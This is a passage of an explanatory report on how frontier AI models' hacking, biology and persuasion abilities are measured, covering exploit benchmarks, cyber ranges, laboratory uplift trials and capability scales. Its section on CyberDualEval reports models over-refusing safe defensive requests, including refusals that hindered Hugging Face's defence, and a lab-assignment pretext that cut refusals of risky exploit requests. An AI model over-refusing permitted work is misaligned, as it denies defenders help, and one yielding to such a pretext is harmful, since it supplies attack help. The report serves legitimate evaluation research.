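If the test had stopped at the first row, it would have been saturated, with Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, looking as good as Mythos Preview. A test that stopped at the second row, as CyberGym roughly does, would have put Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5. Only the lower rows show that Mythos Preview could do something the other models almost never could.

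A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. In the last row, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 both score zero, although Opus 4.7 triggered nearly five times as many flaws. A single pass mark separates only models whose ability is close to it, so comparing very different models requires several pass marks.

Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. A test can saturate at scores below 100% because some of its tasks are faulty. In CyberGym, about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say that no public exploit test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that his firm had judged the public tests useless by the end of 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin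 sells AI-driven security testing, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

Saturation explains only part of the discrepancy. Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used a version of Mythos Preview saved before training had finished, whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's. This is a likelier explanation than saturation for the results on AISI's expert puzzles, because scores of around 70% left plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

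These flaws are all public, so models might also remember published exploits for them. Lee and Brumley changed the memory layout between rounds of grading, which made simple copying useless. In the runs without reminders, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit for doing so. Models could still use general techniques they learned in training, as a human researcher would.

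ExploitBench may already be saturated too. Penligent, a security vendor, discusses a reported score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. If that figure is right, the test stopped distinguishing the best models within about four months of publication.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack in many connected steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and has to reach a protected database and take the data. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

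In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

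Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, such as between 2 successes and 3. Even the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, since a model with a true success rate of 45% would complete 3 or fewer of 10 attempts about 27% of the time and 6 or more about 26% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it before, and the new checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier models had got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial equipment, so their failures were weak evidence of how well they could attack industrial systems.

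As with the computer-use tests, the results look different when unfinished work gets credit. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint both averaged about 22 steps, although most of their attempts failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also credits partial progress, by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones. Partial scores probably matter more here than in an expense claim, because an attacker who has stolen passwords but hasn't reached the database can already do damage.

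The Last Ones is only one scenario, so a model could be unusually well or badly suited to it. The testing company Irregular built CyScenarioBench, which also tests complete, multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI lists success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Mythos Preview also scored higher than Anthropic's generally available model on this test.

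AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An attack that would get the model locked out of a well-run company within minutes can continue until the budget runs out. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. In July, AISI reported that its ranges still lacked these features but that it was developing versions with them.

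Developers have since made stronger claims. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Tests on a cyber range without defenders can't confirm or refute this claim.

### Tokens, turns and time

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how many a model can use in one attempt. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens for its harder puzzles and 100 million for its ranges. On The Last Ones, the best models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million, so Mythos Preview's score of 3 out of 10 might be higher with a larger budget.

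Limiting the tokens a model can use can make a test more informative. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on its shorter tasks over time. Six of those tasks take human experts eight hours or more. Within the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, so the test would no longer separate the best models. However, AISI says that recent models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit may also make progress look smaller than it is.

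Other testers limit time or turns. ExploitGym allows two hours, while ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley prefer turns because a time limit penalises models that run on slow or busy servers. But a real attacker also has to pay for each attempt. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost about $36,428, while nearly the same number of GPT-5.5 runs in Codex cost about $3,075.

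The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap between the two models by spending more on computing, but two findings count against this. Lee and Brumley saw weaker models fail at many different points instead of mostly at the 300-turn limit. In a separate ExploitGym experiment with a six-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours. However, neither study gave GPT-5.5 a much larger budget, and it ran out of time on 36% of ExploitGym's tasks, so more time might well have helped it.

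Instructions can affect results as much as the budget does. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws without reminders and 22 with them. Reminders cut the count for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. Gemini would therefore rank slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in a test without reminders but far behind it in a test with them.

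### Finding flaws nobody knew about

Finding flaws is harder to test than exploiting them. Automatic grading requires flaws that are already known, and those may appear in a model's training data. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and used records of real software instead. The number of serious flaws reported across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to some of those organisations.

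That rise could reflect effort as much as skill. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

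Researchers disagree about whether Mythos Preview improved more at discovering flaws or at exploiting them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes discovery as the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI sees a clear leap in exploitation and an uncertain one in discovery. Epoch AI's view has better support, because tests such as ExploitBench give every model the same flaws and a fixed budget, while counts of reported flaws don't control for how much effort went into finding them.

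The two skills also help each other. When a model exploits a suspected flaw, it shows that the flaw is real, so the software's maintainers don't get a false alarm. This may be why some companies reported few false positives from Mythos Preview. Reducing false positives could matter as much in practice as finding more flaws, since someone has to check every report.

FrontierCyber, another test from Irregular, requires a model both to discover a flaw and to exploit it. The model gets a goal and a piece of current, commercially available software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no known way in. This task is closer to a real attack than solving a puzzle or exploiting a known flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, succeeded 14% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63%. A higher score doesn't show whether the model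 improved at discovery, exploitation or both.

### Separating defence from attack

Nearly all these tests measure the ability to attack. Of about fifteen that Epoch AI collected, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which models read threat reports and write rules for detecting intrusions, is explicitly about defence. The distinction between attack and defence isn't always clear, because defenders sometimes build exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

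*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tries to draw the line within individual tasks. It splits each of 430 tasks based on known flaws into three requests. In the analysis request, the model gets the code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept request, it gets a description of the flaw and has to show that the flaw is real. In the exploit request, it has to turn the same flaw into an attack. Each request starts afresh, so refusing one doesn't stop the model from trying the others.

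The researchers count analysis as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 according to how much work an attacker would still have to do. A level-1 proof of concept shows only that the flaw exists, while a level-4 one amounts to a working attack. Levels 1 and 2 count as safe. The ratings seem to reflect how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built working exploits for 26 of 27 tasks when given a level-4 proof of concept, compared with 15 without one. But the experts found the line between safe and risky hard to draw. In about one in six comparisons between two experts' ratings, the ratings fell on opposite sides of it.

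Saebo and colleagues then measured how well ten models told safe requests from risky ones. If $C$ is the share of safe requests a model accepts and $R$ is the share of risky requests it refuses, then

$$\text{Refusal quality} = C + R - 1.$$

A model that makes every decision correctly scores 1, and one that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. A crude rule that accepts every analysis request and refuses all others would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all the risky ones, for a score of 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to this score, at 0.724, by following the rule almost exactly. It refused even the 157 proofs of concept that the experts had rated as lower risk.

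Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic also refused every proof of concept and every exploit. These four and GPT-6 Astra each refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Refusing safe requests hinders defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, frontier models refused to help with important parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The three open-weight models in the study rarely refused anything. Where the researchers could check the results, these models succeeded on 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

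Company-run filters, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5% of refusals among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the five strictest models' scores of zero on risky requests reflect safeguards rather than skill. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the smallest share of safe requests, 37.6%, but succeeded on 78.1% of the accepted requests that the researchers could check, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8. This comparison is only a rough guide to skill because Opus 5.5 accepted only requests for analysis, while Opus 4.8 also accepted some for proofs of concept.

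A model could provide help before a request was refused. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes worked for a long time before a filter stopped them, and in 12 cases they had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests, but only 20.8% when the request began with a claim that the user was working on a lab assignment.

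## Measuring help with biology, chemistry and persuasion

Testers can find out whether a model can hack by letting it attack a copy of a real program, but they can't have someone make a biological weapon to see whether a model would help, so they rely on substitutes. The cheapest are questions about biology and chemistry. In more demanding tests, the model has to write laboratory instructions or work out why an experiment failed. The most realistic are trials in which some beginners do laboratory work with AI and others do it without. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI help.

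Studies can reach very different results. In one study, AI greatly improved beginners' chances of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material. In another, beginners attempted a similar procedure in a real laboratory, and AI made no clear difference to how many completed it.

### Knowing the answers

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. People with PhDs or similar professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best of them exceeded it by about 60% in relative terms, which means a score of about 61%. Models had also passed the chemistry baseline, but by a smaller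 margin.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed them, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. On the 107 questions that don't require an image, experts scored 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When experts score about 21%, a model can outperform nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

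*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods of removing it from models. The benchmark has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a study of one such method. The score is the share of correct answers. More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity, so the overall score is a weaker measure of biology and chemistry knowledge than the name suggests. Even a high score on the biology questions alone would show only that a model knows facts related to dangerous work, not that it could guide anyone through that work.

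Models can also have the right knowledge and fail to use it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, then asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The test is also small, and each agent attempted each task only once.

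### Writing instructions and solving problems

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. AISI asked models to write protocols for dual-use procedures in biology and had other models grade them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

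On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models overtook experts for the first time on questions that include photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish. Photographs matter because a beginner may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

Laboratory work can be messier than these questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that many existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday experiments can fail, produce ambiguous images or contradict each other. OpenAI's new test has 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data, which is a dual-use skill.

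In the study of instructions for recovering a virus, AISI compared people without a scientific background who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as probability. If $p$ is the probability of success, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

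If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the AI group succeeded, more than three times the share. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would mean that about 82% of the AI group did, well under twice the share. Either would be a large improvement, but readers can easily mistake "4.7 times the odds" for "4.7 times as many people".

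### A trial in a real laboratory

Beginners may fail to carry out a protocol even when it is feasible. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

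The participants worked alone, without protocols or technical training. Their tasks used harmless materials but represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three of the tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models' safety filters were off, so they can't explain any lack of help.

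Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79,$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put AI ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, and even weaker evidence that it does harm.

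Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To get more from the data, the researchers later combined all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantities of RNA, in one statistical model. It estimates that people with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.)

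Suppose 20% of beginners would succeed at some task with the internet alone. The central estimate is that 28% would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so AI could make beginners somewhat less likely to succeed or more than double their success rate. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or no effect. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves more caution than one planned in advance.

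Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. As with computer-use tests, measuring partial progress reveals a difference that is missed when only completed tasks count. This matters in practice here too, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

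Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if "large" means at least a tripling.

The trial also provides evidence about how well AI gives practical guidance, an everyday skill that few tests measure. AI advice helped people start this demanding kind of practical work more than it helped them finish it.

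### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants' opinions support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group also became less convinced that AI was helping them.

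Hong and colleagues suggest another reason tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test might overstate the help a beginner would get. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may leave out an important detail, fail to recognise a wrong answer and not know what to ask next. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can often interpret images.

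In the cell culture task, heavy users of AI did not do significantly better than light users. But AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, beginners who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows whether heavier use causes success, because participants chose how much to use the model, and more determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

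*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November 2026 reanalysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, showed that bad advice from the models was also a serious problem. It looked closely at the DNA assembly task. In the first step, which they could do entirely on a computer, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a method that would join them.

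The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to their notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original rate.

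The 41% figure may overstate beginners' practical skill, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis shows that many people failed before laboratory skill could make much difference. AISI had found a similar weakness in models in 2025: they could look up DNA sequences but struggled to put them together in the right order.

Better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can give users practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They therefore expect a new trial could find more uplift, but testing the advice alone can't show how much more.

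### Old models and newer trials

The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before it ended. The estimate of 1.42 therefore describes models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case even for models of that time. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and no specialised biology software. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

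Trials give better evidence about what happens when people use AI, but they usually test older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier. The median was three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

A trial on computers is quicker to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI did better than beginners with only the internet on several sets of biology tasks. Scale Labs, the research group that led the study, says the beginners with AI also did better than trained experts on some of them.

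The study's headline figure was a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to 17% with it, so beginners using AI still got most answers wrong. (The ratio of these rounded figures is 3.4.) The tasks required no laboratory work, so the result doesn't contradict Hong's. It fits the other evidence that AI helps beginners more with knowledge and planning than with completing a physical procedure.

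### Turning results into a verdict

Developers have to judge from results like these whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is hard because a model can answer questions better than experts without helping a beginner, and a trial can be too small to detect a difference.

Amazon has published a detailed procedure for deciding whether a model exceeds a risk threshold, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The procedure starts from the common ground in developers' policies, which are mostly concerned with whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, helps them reliably and improves materially on what they could do without it. Gupta and colleagues turn each of these criteria into something a study can measure.

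The study first defines a non-expert. In biology, for example, participants must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. Participants then plan a fictional attack that could cause at least 100 casualties. Some use a search engine, some use a model from the start, and some use a search engine on the first day and a model on the second. This design measures help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one. Specialists who don't know which group a plan came from grade its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

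By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. Judging the model by the quality of its instruction would therefore have flagged a risk in all four. Excellent instruction can add little if people can find something nearly as useful online. The study graded written plans, so it can't show whether anyone could have carried them out. Much of the research team also worked for Amazon, a developer with a direct interest in the result.

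Under this framework, uplift is material only if it is meaningfully large and statistically significant. Requiring significance protects against false alarms, but it also makes a developer more likely to clear a model after a small study. Hong's trial would have counted as "no material uplift" even though a doubling of success remained possible. Gupta and colleagues describe an older RAND study that compared only 15 teams planning biological attacks, with and without models from summer 2023, and also found no significant difference. A more cautious developer could state in advance the largest uplift it would tolerate and clear the model only if the whole interval fell below that level. Given the results of Hong's trial, it would clear a model if the limit were a threefold improvement, but not if it were a doubling.

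Gupta and colleagues say that earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on expert judgement, without control groups, random assignment or statistical thresholds set in advance. Expert judgement can still be a sensible basis for precautions, because a developer can't wait two years for a trial before each release. But if a developer announces stronger safeguards on that basis, the announcement is evidence of its experts' fears rather than of measured uplift.

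### Persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than biology, because changing a stranger's mind about a public policy is legal and usually harmless. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. The AI did the persuading itself instead of helping a person do it, so the experiments didn't measure uplift in the usual sense.

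In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Some instead chatted with an AI about something non-political, which gave the researchers a baseline. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

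The 56 human debaters were unusually strong. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much more each group changed opinions than a neutral chat did.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
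| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to rule out chance.

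The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues roughly matched the AI's message length and response time to the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, those that made more claims tended to persuade more.

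In a text chat, AI can say much more than a good debater, but this evidence doesn't show that it is better at choosing what to say. Saying more is an advantage wherever messages have no length or speed limit, though the advantage might be smaller in speech, where nobody can deliver 294 words at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is more precise. Canvassers probably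 have more experience of talking to people than of typing to them, so the result may not apply to face-to-face canvassing.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither still had a detectable effect on donations. A single conversation therefore has a much smaller lasting effect than the first results suggest, though the study didn't test repeated conversations.

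Everyday and risky persuasion overlap so much that these experiments can't measure them separately. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A model that gets better at honest persuasion is therefore likely to get better at dishonest persuasion too.

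## Putting everyday and risky tasks on one scale

A model that scores 60% on a test of office work and 60% on a test of hacking may still be much better at one than the other, because the scores also depend on the questions and the grading. Adding easy questions can raise either score, and giving no credit for unfinished work can lower it.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. Both are presented as tests of reasoning, but the GPQA questions needed less reasoning and more scientific knowledge than the mathematics problems, so the similar scores had different causes. The same model scored 13.3% on the harder OlymMATH problems.

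To make scores comparable, researchers measure models against people, against the rated difficulty of the tasks, or against other models.

### Scoring against people

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to calculate jaggedness. They first convert the model's score on each test into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in standard deviations:

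$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on test $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average score of a group of people, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how much people differ. The limit $C$, which is 3 in the paper's example, cuts off extreme values. Without it, even a mediocre model would get an enormous z-score on a task that almost nobody can do, because nearly everyone would score close to zero and $\sigma_i$ would be tiny.

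The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across $N$ tests, where $\bar z$ is their average:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every test. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores.

The paper's example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

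| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is $(13.20-6.24)/3.5 = 1.99$ and the puzzle z-score is $(41-64.2)/22.8 = -1.02$. Half the gap between them is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics, so its index is lower, and Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini's abilities are becoming smoother.

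Part of that fall comes from the limits of the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 marks in mathematics, so its z-score there could rise by only about 0.5. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, giving an index of about 0.47, half of Gemini 3 Pro's. A model that got everything wrong would have an index of 0.52. To reach 0 with a perfect puzzle score, a model would have to score about 11.7 in mathematics, and solving the remaining problems would make it more "jagged". This limit matters for risky domains because several hacking tests are already close to saturation.

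Turning z-scores into ranks also assumes that human scores follow a bell curve. On that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 2% of people in mathematics and the bottom 15% on the puzzles. But a bell curve with the puzzle test's average and standard deviation would put nearly 6% of people above the maximum score of 100%. Counting how many people the model beat would be more reliable.

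### Choosing the people

The two human groups in the example are not equivalent. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME group as experts and the puzzle group as people. Most adults would probably score close to zero on the AIME, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if it were compared with them. Its index would then rise from 1.5 to about 2.0, even though the model had not changed.

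In a risky domain, the choice of which people to compare a model with can reverse whether it looks better at everyday tasks or risky ones. The next table illustrates this with invented human scores on the office and hacking tests, where the model scored 60% on both.

| Comparison group (invented) | Office average (standard deviation) | Office z-score | Hacking average (standard deviation) | Hacking z-score |
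|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 50% (20 points) | 0.5 | 5% (10 points) | 3 (cut from 5.5) |
| Specialists | 70% (10 points) | −1 | 80% (10 points) | −2 |

The model is far better at hacking than at office work when compared with average adults, but worse at hacking when compared with specialists. The index also falls from 1.25 to 0.5.

Morris and colleagues suggest comparing models with expert programmers when the concern is cybersecurity. Expert programmers are the right group for judging whether a model could replace a skilled attacker. Average adults are more relevant to whether a model has skills that most people lack, though the laboratory trial in biology showed that a model's skill doesn't automatically pass to its user. Researchers should use the same kind of group for both everyday and risky tasks. If they compared a model with average adults on office work but with professionals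 on hacking, the model would look worse at hacking partly because professionals are harder to beat.

Many tests lack the human data that the formula requires. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, for example, compare a model's work with that of one professional per task, so they don't provide a human average and standard deviation. Morris and colleagues calculated real values for only two tests and left fuller measurement to later research. They also compare models with people working unaided, although office workers and hackers both rely on software.

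Even with good data, the index alone can't show whether a model is better at everyday or risky tasks, because swapping its two z-scores gives the same index. Readers need the separate z-scores, which Morris and colleagues call a jaggedness profile. A model with a lower index isn't necessarily safer. They suggest that a very jagged model might need human help to carry out a complicated attack, while a smoother one might have all the necessary skills.

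### Scoring against rated difficulty

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates what each question requires on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the ratings, defines a question's demands as what a fully competent solver would need to answer it correctly.

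Each rating runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. A puzzle about where a misled person will look for a marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the researchers.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, they group the questions by how much logical reasoning each one requires. At each level, they leave out questions with a higher rating on any other scale, so a model doesn't fail a level-2 reasoning question because it also needed level-5 chemistry. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as the level rises. In simplified form,

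$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}},$$

where $d$ is the level of demand, $k$ is how steeply success falls, and $a$ is the model's ability. When $d = a$, the model succeeds half the time. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model should solve about half the questions at exactly level 4, and fewer at level 5.

This explains the uneven scores of the small DeepSeek model. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical question on GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics problems, requires levels 2, 1 and 0, in the same order, and the model scored 90.5%. The harder OlymMATH problems require about level 4, and sometimes 5. Near the limit of a model's ability, a small increase in difficulty can lower its score sharply.

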